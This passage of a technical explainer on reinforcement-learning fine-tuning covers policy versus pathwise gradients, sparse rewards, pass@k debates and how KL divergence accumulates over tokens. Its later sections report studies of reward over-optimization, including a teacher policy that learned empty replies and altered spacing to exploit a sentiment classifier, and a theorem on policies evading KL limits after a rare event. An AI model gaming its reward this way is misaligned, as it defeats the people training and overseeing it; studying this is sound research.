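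Using this slope can greatly reduce the number of images needed to estimate the gradient. Suppose an image has d pixel values, all with an average of zero and unit noise, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. The slope is then the same everywhere, so the pathwise gradient is exact after one image. The policy gradient multiplies a single number, the reward, by the whole list of noise values. Its expected squared error for one image is d + 1 times the squared length of the true gradient, so a program must average about d + 1 images to bring the error down to the size of the gradient. For color images at 224 by 224 pixels, that is roughly 150,000 images.

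The advantage is less extreme in real generators, but still large. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) used a method called DRaFT to carry the gradient of a reward back through the sampling process of Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model that turns text prompts into images. The prompts were the names of 45 common animals, and the reward came from the LAION aesthetic predictor, a network trained to rate images from 1 to 10. DRaFT raised this score more than 200 times faster than DDPO, which trains diffusion models by policy gradient.

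Carrying the gradient back through all 50 denoising steps could make it grow out of control. Using only the last few steps worked much better, and using only the last one gave the best reward for the computation used.

Pathwise training also takes a lot of memory and requires a differentiable reward, as Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024) note in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*. If the score comes from a physical simulation, for example, developers have to train a differentiable stand-in first, even though the simulation already gives accurate scores. A policy gradient can use the simulation directly.

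### Rewards that no sample earns

Suppose a program rewards exactly one response, a six-digit code, and the policy gives each correct digit a probability of one in ten. The whole code has a probability of one in a million. The chance that a batch of 1,000 responses misses it is

(1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.999

In 99.9 percent of batches, every reward is zero and so is the estimated gradient. The first success takes a million responses on average. The true gradient is also tiny, which limits how much a perfect estimate would help. At a probability of one in a million, raising the log-odds of the code by a small amount raises the expected reward by only a millionth of that amount.

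Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, derive the same result for GRPO, a common method for training language models on problems with checkable answers. GRPO draws a group of responses to one prompt and computes each advantage as

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (s + ε)

where r̄ is the group's average reward, s is the standard deviation of its rewards and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If all responses fail, every rᵢ equals r̄, so every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the reward part of the update. A group in which every response succeeds contributes nothing either. But a single success in a group of 1,000 gets an advantage of about 32, while each failure gets about −0.03. A rare success can therefore have a strong effect once it turns up.

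The result is different if the program gives partial credit for each correct digit. In a batch of 1,000, about 100 responses have the first digit right, about 100 have the second right, and so on. The updates can make all six correct digits more likely at once, and after enough updates the policy regularly writes the full code, even if no response contained it at the start. Policy gradient updates can move a model far from the base model if, at each stage, some sampled responses score slightly better than others.

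A pathwise gradient can also point toward outputs that the generator has never produced. If a generator draws images with a brightness near 50 and the reward peaks at 200, the slope at 50 points toward brighter images. But this depends on the reward as well as on the output being an image. If a program awards 1 point for one exact image and nothing for all others, the slope is zero almost everywhere, so the pathwise gradient gives no direction. A learned score has a slope even for images unlike any in its training data. Gradient ascent on an ordinary classifier produces fooling images by following such a slope.

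Optimizing text is therefore difficult for two reasons that people tend to confuse. First, tokens are discrete, so we can't take a derivative through them. Second, some rewards are all-or-nothing, such as a check on the final answer to a mathematics problem, and this would still be a difficulty if tokens were continuous.

### Text GANs and attempts to restore the gradient

In the late 2010s, researchers tried to repeat the success of image GANs on text. An image generator learns from the gradient that its discriminator sends back through the picture. Sampling discrete tokens blocks that gradient, so a text generator had to treat the discriminator's score as a reward and learn by policy gradient, or use an approximation. Most teams first trained the generator by imitation and then added a little adversarial training. According to de Masson d'Autume and colleagues, evaluations found the resulting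 models no better than those trained by imitation alone.

ScratchGAN, by de Masson d'Autume and colleagues, was the first model they knew of to match imitation-trained models without this head start, on news sentences and Wikipedia text. They needed very large batches to average out the noise, and regularization to stabilize the discriminator. They also rewarded every token. Early in training, the discriminator can easily recognize every complete sentence as fake, so a single reward at the end would give the generator nothing to learn from. Rewarding each token solves this problem, as partial credit does for digits.

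Kumar and Tsvetkov (2020), in *End-to-End Differentiable GANs for Text Generation*, removed the obstacle by having the generator pass word vectors straight to the discriminator without choosing words, which made the whole system differentiable. Their GAN was more stable than other text GANs and outperformed them, but it still did worse than imitation training. They suggest that text generation also places demands on the network's design, and that the distance their GAN minimizes has a different meaning for text than for images. If so, the missing gradient was only one of the reasons text GANs performed poorly.

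Other workarounds keep the tokens and approximate the derivative. The simplest gives the reward model a blend of embeddings, weighted by the policy's probabilities. This can favor the wrong policy. Suppose an embedding is a single number e and the reward is r(e) = e − e². Token A is at 0 and scores 0, while token B is at 3 and scores −6, so the best policy always writes A. But if B has probability p, the blend is at 3p and scores 3p − 9p², which is highest at p = 1/6. Training on the blend therefore makes the policy write B one time in six, because a point between the tokens scores higher than either token.

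Gumbel-softmax makes the blend more like a real choice. If a program adds noise from a particular distribution, the Gumbel distribution, to the log-probability of each token, the token with the highest total is an exact random draw from the policy. Gumbel-softmax replaces this choice with a blend whose weights are

yᵢ = exp((log pᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σ exp((log pⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

where gᵢ is the noise for token i and τ is a temperature. At a low temperature, nearly all the weight goes to one token, so the input resembles real text. The gradient is then close to zero for most draws and very large for a few, which makes it noisy. Raising the temperature reduces the noise but brings back the blends, and with them the bias. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues describe the choice for text GANs in these terms: REINFORCE is unbiased but has high variance, while Gumbel-softmax has lower variance but is biased.

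With the straight-through estimate, the reward model scores the actual token, but the program computes the gradient as if the input had been a blend, so the gradient may be wrong even though the score is correct. When the policy writes A in the example, the slope of the reward at A is 1 and B lies 3 away. The method therefore estimates that each unit of probability moved from A to B gains 3 points, when it actually loses 6.

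One can also use the gradient to search for a better text directly. For a token with embedding e and a possible replacement with embedding e′, the estimated new score is

r(e′) ≈ r(e) + (e′ − e) · ∇r(e)

The program can use a single gradient to rank every token in the vocabulary as a replacement at a given position. It then computes the actual scores of the most promising candidates and keeps the best. This check is essential because the formula again predicts a gain of 3 for replacing A with B. The method only considers real texts, but it needs many evaluations for each accepted change and has to start again for each new text. Nothing keeps the sentence readable unless the score also includes the base model's probability.

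None of these methods makes text as easy to optimize as images. They work best when tokens with nearby embeddings have similar rewards, but this condition easily fails, since replacing "now" with "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning.

### How an update on one prompt affects other prompts

Searching for a single high-scoring text does not change the model. A policy gradient changes weights that the model uses for every prompt, so a behavior learned on one prompt can appear on others.

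The last layer of a language model shows how an update on one prompt affects other prompts. This layer computes each token's score as the dot product of the token's weights w and the model's internal representation h of the text so far. An update that makes a token more likely after a prompt with representation h adds a multiple of h, say ch, to w. On another prompt, with representation h′, the token's score then changes by c(h · h′). The more the two representations point in the same direction, the more of the change carries over. Updates to earlier layers spread in more complicated ways, but for the same reason.

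A polite opening that earned reward on questions about cooking will therefore probably appear in answers about gardening. Skills can spread too. If a policy fails every attempt at a hard problem, that problem contributes no signal, and Cai and colleagues call it inert training data. Updates from easier problems can still change the policy's answers to it and may raise the chance of a correct one.

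In *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on the 45 animal names with the aesthetic score as the reward. The training carried over to prompts outside that list, such as "Four wolves in the park" and "A dog on the moon". But at the same aesthetic score, images from two earlier fine-tuning methods matched the requested colours, numbers and places less well than images from the team's own method.

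### Whether reward training goes beyond the base model

If a policy gradient can only reinforce what the policy has sampled, reward training might only make a base model's occasional successes more frequent. Researchers have tested this on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer to a mathematics or programming problem. Their main measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Pass@1 measures ordinary performance, while pass@256 roughly estimates how many of the problems the model can solve at all.

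The two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10 percent of attempts and problem B in 2 percent. Its average pass@1 is 6 percent, and with 256 attempts it almost always solves both. Reward training then raises the success rate on A to 90 percent and lowers the rate on B to 0.01 percent. Average pass@1 rises to 45 percent, but average pass@256 falls to about 51 percent because the model now rarely solves B even with 256 attempts.

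Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) report this kind of narrowing in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. The range of problems a model could solve often shrank as training progressed. They compared which problems each model solved and measured how probable the base models made the trained models' solutions. They concluded that the base models could already produce the trained models' reasoning. Six popular training algorithms performed similarly. Distillation, in which a model imitates the worked solutions of a stronger one, did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

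Cai and colleagues found much the same with five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, tested on two years of the AIME competition and on MATH500. Standard reward training lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points.

They then tried to extend the range. In each of three rounds, they drew 256 samples per problem, repeated this with three random seeds, and recorded how many attempts the first success took. They chose ten problems that needed more than 32 attempts and ten that needed more than 256. A teacher model wrote solutions to these twenty, and the policy learned to imitate them before another phase of GRPO. Average pass@256 ended 9.8 points above the base models. This is good evidence that a little outside help can make reward training useful on problems where it had stalled, but it doesn't show that reward training alone can go beyond the base model, because the teacher supplied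 solutions that the policy had rarely or never found.

The opposing view is that reward training can combine a model's existing abilities into new ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers theoretical and experimental support for this view. It argues that training makes the model better at sub-tasks it can already solve, and that these then combine into complex chains of reasoning absent from the base model. It also cites other studies in which pass@k rose substantially after training. Cai and colleagues cite work in which longer, carefully controlled training extended the range of problems a model could solve.

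Reward training can plausibly teach a model to solve problems it almost never solved before, even if it only reinforces steps the model could already sometimes do. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right 10 percent of the time, independently of the others. It solves the problem once in ten billion attempts, so no realistic number of samples would include a solution. But if easier problems exercise each step separately, reward training can raise the model's accuracy on every step to 95 percent. The model then solves the ten-step problem about 60 percent of the time.

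Some of the disagreement is about what pass@256 measures. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random would hit the right one within 256 attempts about 23 percent of the time. A base model's pass@256 may therefore include lucky guesses. Cai and colleagues mention studies that consider the reasoning as well as the answer, with results more favourable to reward training.

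The usual way of computing token probabilities gives every token some chance at every position, so the base model could produce any text, and "beyond the base model" can't mean texts it could never produce. The limit is practical and depends on the number of samples and on whether easier rewards lead toward the hard ones. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that rewards are especially sparse when a subject or style of reasoning is new to the model. The evidence of narrowing is convincing for standard recipes on small models and hard problems with all-or-nothing rewards, but it doesn't establish a ceiling for reward training in general. The ten-step example suggests that the choice of training problems matters a great deal.

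### Policy gradient and pathwise gradient on the same image models

Reward-trained text and reward-optimized pictures often differ in training method as well as medium, since text is usually trained with a policy gradient and pictures are often optimized with a pathwise one. Diffusion models let researchers separate these two differences. Each denoising step is a random draw with a known probability, so DDPO can treat the steps like a language model's tokens and raise the probability of those that led to a high-scoring image. Researchers can then train the same model on the same reward with either method. With a KL penalty, both methods also have the same ideal result, which according to Uehara and colleagues has the form of π*, the optimum for text.

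Both methods over-optimize the reward. Clark and colleagues saw DRaFT improve the images at first, then repeatedly produce nearly the same high-scoring picture. In *ImageReFL*, Sorokin, Nakhodnov and colleagues (2025) studied ReFL, a pathwise method that uses only one late denoising step. As the score rose, faces became more alike across prompts and spots of light appeared in the backgrounds. When Zhang and colleagues compared DDPO with AlignProp, a pathwise method, at an aesthetic score of about 7, both gave their images a uniform style, background and sunlight.

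It is less clear which method over-optimizes more. Zhang and colleagues describe policy gradients as less prone to over-optimization but slower to learn. They trained a model on one reward and scored its images with others, such as ImageReward, which predicts people's preferences among images for a given prompt. Falling scores on the other rewards are a sign that the images fit the training reward too closely. They also found that DDPO over-optimized more when they increased its updates from 2 to 100 per round of sampling. The model was still generating images and DDPO was still using the same type of gradient, so a method's settings can matter as well as its type.

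Kang and colleagues found no such advantage for the policy gradient. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the pathwise methods DRaFT and ReFL reached high aesthetic scores, but their images became less varied and matched the prompts less well. DDPO's images also lost variety quickly, and it never reached a comparable aesthetic score. In another experiment, each method could request only a limited number of true aesthetic scores. PPO, a widely used policy gradient method, learned from these scores directly. The pathwise methods SEIKO and SQDF, the latter developed by the team, used them to train a differentiable approximation of the scorer and followed its gradient. All three methods included a KL penalty, and higher numbers are better in every column.

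| Method | Gradient | Aesthetic score (target) | ImageReward | Variety (DreamSim) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with KL | Policy | 6.63 | −1.35 | 0.44 |
| SEIKO, version 1 | Pathwise | 7.80 | −1.69 | 0.24 |
| SEIKO, version 2 | Pathwise | 7.49 | −1.08 | 0.32 |
| SQDF, version 1 | Pathwise | 7.87 | 1.14 | 0.53 |
| SQDF, version 2 | Pathwise | 7.87 | 1.10 | 0.54 |

The two versions of SEIKO differ in how they allow for uncertainty in the stand-in. On ImageReward, PPO scores between them, and SQDF scores far higher than all three. SEIKO and SQDF, the two pathwise methods, therefore differ more from each other than SEIKO does from PPO. Unlike SEIKO, SQDF applies the gradient to a one-step prediction of the finished image, gives early denoising steps less weight and reuses earlier samples. When Kang and colleagues removed the lower weight for early steps, the aesthetic score ended higher, but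 variety and the match with the prompt dropped significantly. The comparison deserves some caution because Kang and colleagues were testing their own method, and PPO's ImageReward score varied widely over only three runs. Still, the result makes it hard to blame over-optimization on the pathwise gradient itself.

A diffusion model settles the composition of an image in its early denoising steps and refines it in the late ones, so developers can confine the effect of a reward to the later steps. Sorokin and colleagues let the original model perform the first 10 of 40 steps and the reward-trained model the remaining 30. The images kept their visual quality and became noticeably more varied. An ordinary language model has no comparable late stage, because it writes from left to right and never returns to refine a token.

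Some image generators work more like language models, building a picture by choosing codes one at a time from a fixed list. A second network then turns the codes into pixels. Choosing a code blocks the derivative just as choosing a word does, so these generators need a policy gradient or one of the approximations. Microsoft's researchers tested a simple version of this case on faces whose colours they had reduced to a small set of values. Their policy gradient produced recognizable faces, and on handwritten digits it outperformed a method that relied on a continuous relaxation. When they used it to generate 64 characters of English at once, it spelled most words correctly but produced phrases such as "What was like one of the July 2". These experiments show that a policy gradient can produce good pictures from discrete values, but that the same method leaves more visible faults in text, where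 a few wrong characters can spoil a sentence. They don't measure over-optimization against a fixed score, because the reward came from a discriminator that kept changing during training.

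## How KL divergence adds up over the tokens of a sequence

Reward training changes the probability of each token, and the KL penalty depends on the combined effect of these changes over the whole response. In a long response, changes too small to notice at any one token can add up to a large departure from the base model. A policy can also differ sharply from the base model at only a few tokens and still write something that the base model would almost never have written.

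### The chain rule

A model's probability for a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the log-ratio of two models' probabilities is a sum. For a response x of T tokens, with x₍<t₎ for the text before token t,

log [π(x)/π₀(x)] = Σ log [π(xₜ | x₍<t₎) / π₀(xₜ | x₍<t₎)]

The KL divergence is the average of the left side over the policy's responses. To average the right side, first hold the text before token t fixed. Averaging over the policy's next token gives the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions at that point, KLₜ. Then average over the texts that the policy might have written so far:

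KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[Σ KLₜ]

This is the chain rule, which is exact and doesn't assume that the tokens are independent. It also holds when responses differ in length. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Sparse but Critical* by padding every response to a maximum length with repeated end tokens. Both models assign these extra tokens probability 1, so they add nothing to the divergence.

The KL divergence at each token is weighted by how often the policy writes the text before it. Suppose the base model starts an answer with "Yes" or "No" equally often, while the policy starts with "Yes" 90 percent of the time. The first token then contributes 0.37 nats. After "Yes", the two models assign the same probabilities to what follows. After "No", the policy always writes "never", which the base model does only 10 percent of the time, so the divergence there is ln 10, or 2.30 nats. Because the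 policy writes "No" in only a tenth of its answers, the second token adds 0.23 nats, for a total of 0.60. If the policy wrote "No" half the time, the first token would add nothing and the second would add 1.15 nats.

An early token therefore affects the KL of later ones, and some training software leaves out this effect. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, point out that programs often add up a separate gradient for each token's KL, treating the text before it as fixed. In the example, that gradient would make "never" less likely after "No", but would leave out the reduction in later KL that comes from writing "No" less often.

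They found a worse error in several papers and open-source projects. The log-ratio of a sampled response is a correct estimate of the KL divergence, but differentiating it directly gives ∇log π(x), which averages to zero, so the penalty only adds noise to the training. Differentiating another popular estimate the same way gives the gradient of KL(π₀ ‖ π), which has the two models in the wrong order. In small test problems, this led to a different policy from the intended one. The coefficient β that developers report is therefore weak evidence of how strongly the penalty restrained their model.

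### Ten nats from a thousand small changes

Suppose the base model has two equally likely options for a token, and reward training raises the probability of one of them from 50 to 57 percent. The KL divergence at that token is

0.57 · ln(0.57/0.50) + 0.43 · ln(0.43/0.50) ≈ 0.01 nats

By the chain rule, making the same change at each of 1,000 tokens gives a total KL divergence of about 10 nats, and at each of 10,000 tokens about 100 nats. In real text, the divergence varies more from token to token, because many tokens are nearly certain and others have dozens of plausible alternatives, but the per-token divergences still add up to the total.

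Best-of-n sampling gives a sense of how large 10 nats is. Let u be a response's rank by reward, as the fraction of the base model's responses that score lower. For a single draw from the base model, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The highest of n draws has the density n · uⁿ⁻¹, so its log-ratio to the base model is ln n + (n − 1) · ln u. Under this density the average of ln u is −1/n, which gives

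KL(best-of-n ‖ π₀) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Best-of-n sampling has a KL divergence from the original model of about ln n − (n − 1)/n nats, so reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 samples, and reaching 100 nats would take about 7 × 10⁴³. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) makes the same comparison with reinforcement learning, which had typically reached about 10 nats on tasks such as summarization before true quality began to fall.

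Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. If a model has two equally likely responses, always choosing the better one gives a KL divergence of only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n rises. The derivation above fails here because it assumes that no two draws are the same response. If δ is the probability of the most likely response, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. The error is negligible for a sequence of 1,000 coin flips, even at n = 60,000, because there are so many possible outcomes, but it can be large for a short factual question.

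Selecting among n whole responses moves away from the base model slowly, because the KL divergence grows only with roughly the logarithm of n. Selecting piece by piece is much faster. Suppose a program writes a response in 16 blocks, drafts each block four times and keeps the best draft before going on. Each block adds at most ln 4 − 3/4 ≈ 0.64 nats, for a total of about 10. The program drafts only as much text as four full responses, while ordinary best-of-n would need about 60,000 responses to reach the same KL divergence. The two methods may not earn the same reward, because blockwise selection has to score unfinished text. But Beirami and colleagues report that it generally reaches similar trade-offs between reward and KL with n about ten times smaller. Reward training can move the model further still, since it can adjust the choice at every token.

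### What a KL limit restricts

A reward might count how often a response uses "begin" instead of "start", in a text with 1,000 places where either would do. The base model uses "begin" about 500 times, with a standard deviation of 16. A policy that chooses it 57 percent of the time uses it about 570 times. The highest count among 60,000 base-model responses is typically about 567. The policy is therefore about as selective as picking the highest-scoring of 60,000 responses, although a reader of one response from either would probably notice nothing.

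A general inequality describes this limit. Take any set of responses, such as all those that contain a false claim, and let q be the base model's probability of producing one of them and p the policy's. Sorting responses into two groups discards information, and discarding information can't increase a KL divergence, so

p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)] ≤ KL(π ‖ π₀)

If the policy always produces a response from the set, p = 1 and the inequality becomes ln(1/q) ≤ KL. With a KL of 10 nats, a policy can restrict itself to a set that makes up one in 22,000 of the base model's responses, but not to a rarer set.

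The limit is looser for behaviour that the policy shows only some of the time. With 10 nats, a kind of response that the base model produces once in a million attempts can make up as much as 76 percent of the policy's responses. With one nat, it can still reach about 9 percent.

The inequality does not depend on what the responses say. In "The bridge is now safe to cross", suppose the base model gives "not" a probability of 40 percent in place of "now". Making "not" certain adds ln 2.5, or 0.92 nats, of KL divergence and could get someone killed. Preferring "begin" to "start" a thousand times adds ten times as much and harms nobody. If the base model finds a correct proof once in a billion attempts, producing it every time requires 20.7 nats. KL divergence therefore limits harm only as far as harmful responses are rare under the base model. A limit of 100 nats rules out very little, since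 a policy could stay within it and always recite a particular 20-token sentence, even if the base model gives each token a probability of 1 percent.

### Total and average penalties

A total penalty adds up the log-ratios over the response, while an average penalty divides that sum by the number of tokens. "Per-token penalty" can mean either. It often means penalizing each token for its own KL as the policy generates it, and those penalties add up to the total. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) note in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* that this is equivalent to penalizing the whole response at once, as long as training doesn't discount later tokens.

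The two kinds of limit differ more as responses get longer. The table compares a total limit of 10 nats with an average limit of 0.01 nats per token, for responses where every token is a choice between two equally likely options.

| Tokens in the response | Shift from 50% under the total limit | Shift from 50% under the average limit | Total KL under the average limit | Rarest set the policy can always hit under the average limit |
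|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | to 72% | to 57% | 1 nat | 1 in 2.7 |
| 1,000 | to 57% | to 57% | 10 nats | 1 in 22,000 |
| 10,000 | to 52% | to 57% | 100 nats | 1 in 2.7 × 10⁴³ |

A limit on total KL keeps the policy's selectivity the same at every length, so each token in a longer response has to stay closer to the base model. A limit on average KL per token keeps the text equally close at every token, but lets selectivity grow exponentially with length. If a response consists of ten unrelated letters, it makes sense to allow each letter its own 10 nats, but a total limit is safer for one long argument that a single bad step would ruin.

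Penalizing the average KL per token also encourages longer responses. Suppose a response diverges from the base model by a total of 10 nats over 100 tokens, an average of 0.1 per token. Adding 900 tokens on which the two models make identical predictions lowers the average to 0.01, even though the first 100 tokens haven't changed. The total is still 10 nats, so a penalty on the total would stay the same.

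A total penalty may restrict some parts of a model's reasoning more than others. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, divide a model's reasoning into attempts at a problem and decisions about whether to stop or try again. An attempt can add hundreds of terms to the penalty, one for each token, while a decision adds only one. They conclude that the penalty holds back changes to how the model solves problems much more than changes to how it checks its work. But this depends on the terms being similar in size. If a policy closely matches the base model on nearly every token of an attempt, hundreds of terms may add up to less than the single term for the decision.

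### Where reward training changes a response

Meng and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team measured how these changes are distributed. They compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained on mathematics problems with checkable answers. One was trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that has no KL penalty and lets the probability of an unlikely token rise further in each update. The other was trained with SimpleRL, a more restrictive recipe. The team had the trained models answer AIME competition problems and, at each position, computed both the trained and the base model's distribution over the next token.

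The difference was close to zero at more than 83 percent of positions for the DAPO model and more than 98 percent for the SimpleRL model. On average, it was largest near the start of a response, where a model chooses its approach, and rose slightly again near the end, where it formats the answer and stops. Individual responses varied a great deal, with large differences scattered throughout. When the team trained the same base model by imitation instead, far more positions changed, so further training doesn't always change so few positions.

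Even where the trained and base models differed strongly, the trained model's most likely token was usually plausible under the base model. It was among the base model's top three tokens in over 80 percent of these cases for DAPO and over 90 percent for SimpleRL. Only about 5 percent of the DAPO model's most likely tokens had a probability below 0.01 under the base model.

To test whether these few positions matter, the researchers let one model write a response and replaced some of its tokens with the other model's choices. They replaced tokens only where the two models' distributions differed by more than a set threshold, and they limited the number of replacements per response. After the last allowed replacement, the first model finished the response alone. The table shows the results for AIME 2024, counting only replacements that changed the token.

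| Model writing | Tokens taken from | Tokens changed per response | Accuracy without changes | Accuracy with changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | above 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% | below 8.3% |
| Base | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | above 44% |
| DAPO | Base | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | below 8.5% |

On AIME 2025, replacing an average of 13 of the base model's tokens with the SimpleRL model's raised its accuracy from 5.3 percent to over 14 percent, slightly above the SimpleRL model's own score. Accuracy changed gradually with the number of replacements, and even the first few had a measurable effect. Most of the tokens that ruined the trained models' answers looked reasonable, and a person might have considered them interchangeable with the originals.

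This is strong evidence that a small share of tokens accounts for most of the gain in accuracy. But the trained model supplied the tokens and determined where they went, so it doesn't mean the base model was only 38 tokens away from solving the problems by itself.

The experiment also doesn't tell us how the KL divergence is distributed, because Meng and colleagues measured a different quantity, the Jensen–Shannon divergence. With m for the average of the two distributions at a position, it is

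JS = ½ · KL(π₀ ‖ m) + ½ · KL(π ‖ m)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence treats the two models symmetrically and never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, whereas KL has no upper limit. If the policy always writes a token that the base model gives a probability of one in a thousand, the KL at that position is 6.9 nats, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence is less than 0.7. The Jensen–Shannon divergence also doesn't add up over tokens as simply as KL does. An exact sum provably needs a different weighting of the two models at each position, depending on the text so far.

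Such a measurement can also miss small changes that add up over a sequence. Moving a choice from 50 to 57 percent gives a Jensen–Shannon divergence of about 0.0025, far below the 0.1 that the team used to mark a large difference. A model with this change at each of 1,000 tokens would seem almost identical to its base model at every position, but the KL divergence of about 0.01 nats per token would add up to 10 nats over the sequence. A bound in the same paper allows for a gap of this size. If a mixed model copies the trained model wherever the KL divergence between the trained and base models exceeds ε, and follows the base model at the remaining N positions, it can still be up to ε · N nats from the trained model. With ε = 0.01 and N = 1,000, this limit is also 10 nats, though the team expects the actual figure to be much smaller.

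### Behaviour that becomes cheaper once it has started

In the examples so far, each change adds the same amount to the KL divergence however often the policy repeats it. But the base model's predictions depend on the earlier text, so a behaviour can become more likely once it has begun. Suppose a policy plays a teacher in a written conversation and always sends empty replies. The base model gives the first empty reply a probability of 1 in 500. The probability rises to 1 in 4 for the second, 80 percent for the third, and 99 percent for each one after that. The KL divergence is 7.9 nats after ten empty replies and only 8.8 after a hundred.

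The total can even have a fixed ceiling. Suppose the base model's probability for any conversation is a mixture of two predictions, one for an ordinary teacher and one for a silent teacher, with a weight of w on the silent one. Then

π₀(x) ≥ w · s(x)

where s(x) is the silent teacher's probability for conversation x. A policy that copies the silent teacher therefore has a KL divergence of at most ln(1/w) from the base model. With w = 0.001, that is 6.9 nats, whether the conversation lasts a minute or a year.

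*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a theorem about an ideal imitator. The imitator observes trusted people's actions and predicts what they would do next by Solomonoff induction, a form of Bayesian prediction that considers every computable hypothesis. A hypothesis whose program is ℓ bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so simpler hypotheses start with more weight, and Bayes' rule updates the weights as data arrive.

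Now choose a utility function U to maximize, an event E that happens for the first time, and any target v below the highest utility that an agent could expect from that point. The theorem states that some policy exceeds the target while its KL divergence from the imitator, over everything it does afterwards, is at most

Δ · ln 2 nats, with Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ) + d

K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something, ξ is the imitator's probability for the history so far, and d is a small constant. (The theorem as published divides by ln 2 instead of multiplying, which gives a looser bound than the proof supports.)

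The proof uses the same kind of mixture as the silent-teacher example. Each hypothesis about the trusted people has a second version that makes the same predictions until E happens, then predicts that they will pursue U with near-perfect success. The second version's program is at most Δ bits longer, so its starting weight is at least 2 to the power −Δ times that of the original. Since E has never happened, the two have always made the same predictions, and no amount of data could have changed their relative weights. When E happens, at least a 2 to the power −Δ share of the imitator's total weight is on the prediction that people will now maximize U. This share takes the place of w, so a policy that maximizes U has a KL divergence of at most Δ · ln 2 nats from the imitator.

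The bound doesn't depend on how long the policy continues, or on whether the trusted people would ever have behaved that way. A policy can also copy the imitator, adding no KL divergence, until a suitable event occurs. More training data helps only by including more of the simple events, and the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. If Δ were 100 bits, the KL divergence would be 69 nats. Over 10,000 tokens, this averages less than 0.007 nats per token, which is within the average limit in the earlier table.

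The theorem comes from a difference between the imitator and the people it imitates. An imitator that isn't sure what people would do assigns some probability to things they would never do. A policy that copies the imitator exactly therefore has zero KL divergence from the imitator but infinite KL divergence from the people.

It is less clear how far this applies to real language models. Solomonoff induction can't be computed, and a neural network isn't guaranteed to give every simple hypothesis a similar share of weight. The theorem proves that a policy exists but doesn't show that training would find it. It is also of little use when the KL limit is tight, because 10 nats correspond to a Δ of only 14 bits, less than two characters of ordinary program text. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that today's systems are too weak to fail in exactly this way, and regard the result as a warning about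 more careful and open-minded predictors.

They also propose a remedy, a pessimistic imitator that considers several plausible hypotheses about the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis assigns it. These probabilities may add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks for help. If the true hypothesis is among those it considers, a policy within 10 nats of the imitator is also within 10 nats of the trusted people. But nobody yet has a practical way to build such an imitator.

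### The silent teacher in practice

The silent teacher comes from an experiment by the same team. They used Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, to write the student's side of a conversation and as the base model for the teacher. A sentiment classifier rated how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and this rating was the teacher's reward. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

The researchers first tried the usual method, a fixed penalty per nat of KL divergence, but couldn't find a penalty that worked. A small one failed to constrain the policy once it had found a high-reward strategy, and a large one kept it from learning anything. They then built a policy whose total KL divergence over the whole conversation couldn't exceed a set limit. They trained three policies with a limit of 20 nats and four with a limit of 10, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less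 reward than the others.

When allowed 20 nats of KL divergence, the policy learned to give empty replies. The student then did the same, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. The policy also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the 256 tokens and so earned more rewards. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few replies, and later empty replies added almost none. When allowed only 10 nats, the policy moved toward empty replies but couldn't make them certain or change the spacing.

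To test total against average KL directly, Cohen and colleagues retrained the policies on longer conversations, of 512 tokens, with the same total limits. This halved the average KL per token. The share of empty replies stayed about the same under the 10-nat limit and rose under the 20-nat limit, whereas it should have fallen if the average determined how strange a conversation looks. They conclude that developers should think in terms of total KL.

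Reward training also made the teacher worse. GPT-3.5-turbo, another language model, compared pairs of transcripts and rated the base model's teacher above the 20-nat teacher 89 percent of the time and above the 10-nat teacher 85 percent of the time.

The experiment supports the claim that a policy can use a small KL allowance to start a simple behaviour that the base model will then continue. The researchers point out that it doesn't test the theorem's claim that policies with near-maximal reward are simple. They also argue that silent teachers are much rarer in the training data than in the base model's predictions. Ten nats correspond to one conversation in 22,000, and they find it implausible that so many real teachers would keep answering a student with silence. This is a guess, since they didn't examine the data. Web pages contain plenty of templates and badly copied transcripts with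 empty lines after a speaker's name. The experiment also used only one base model and one reward.

### Tokens and denoising steps

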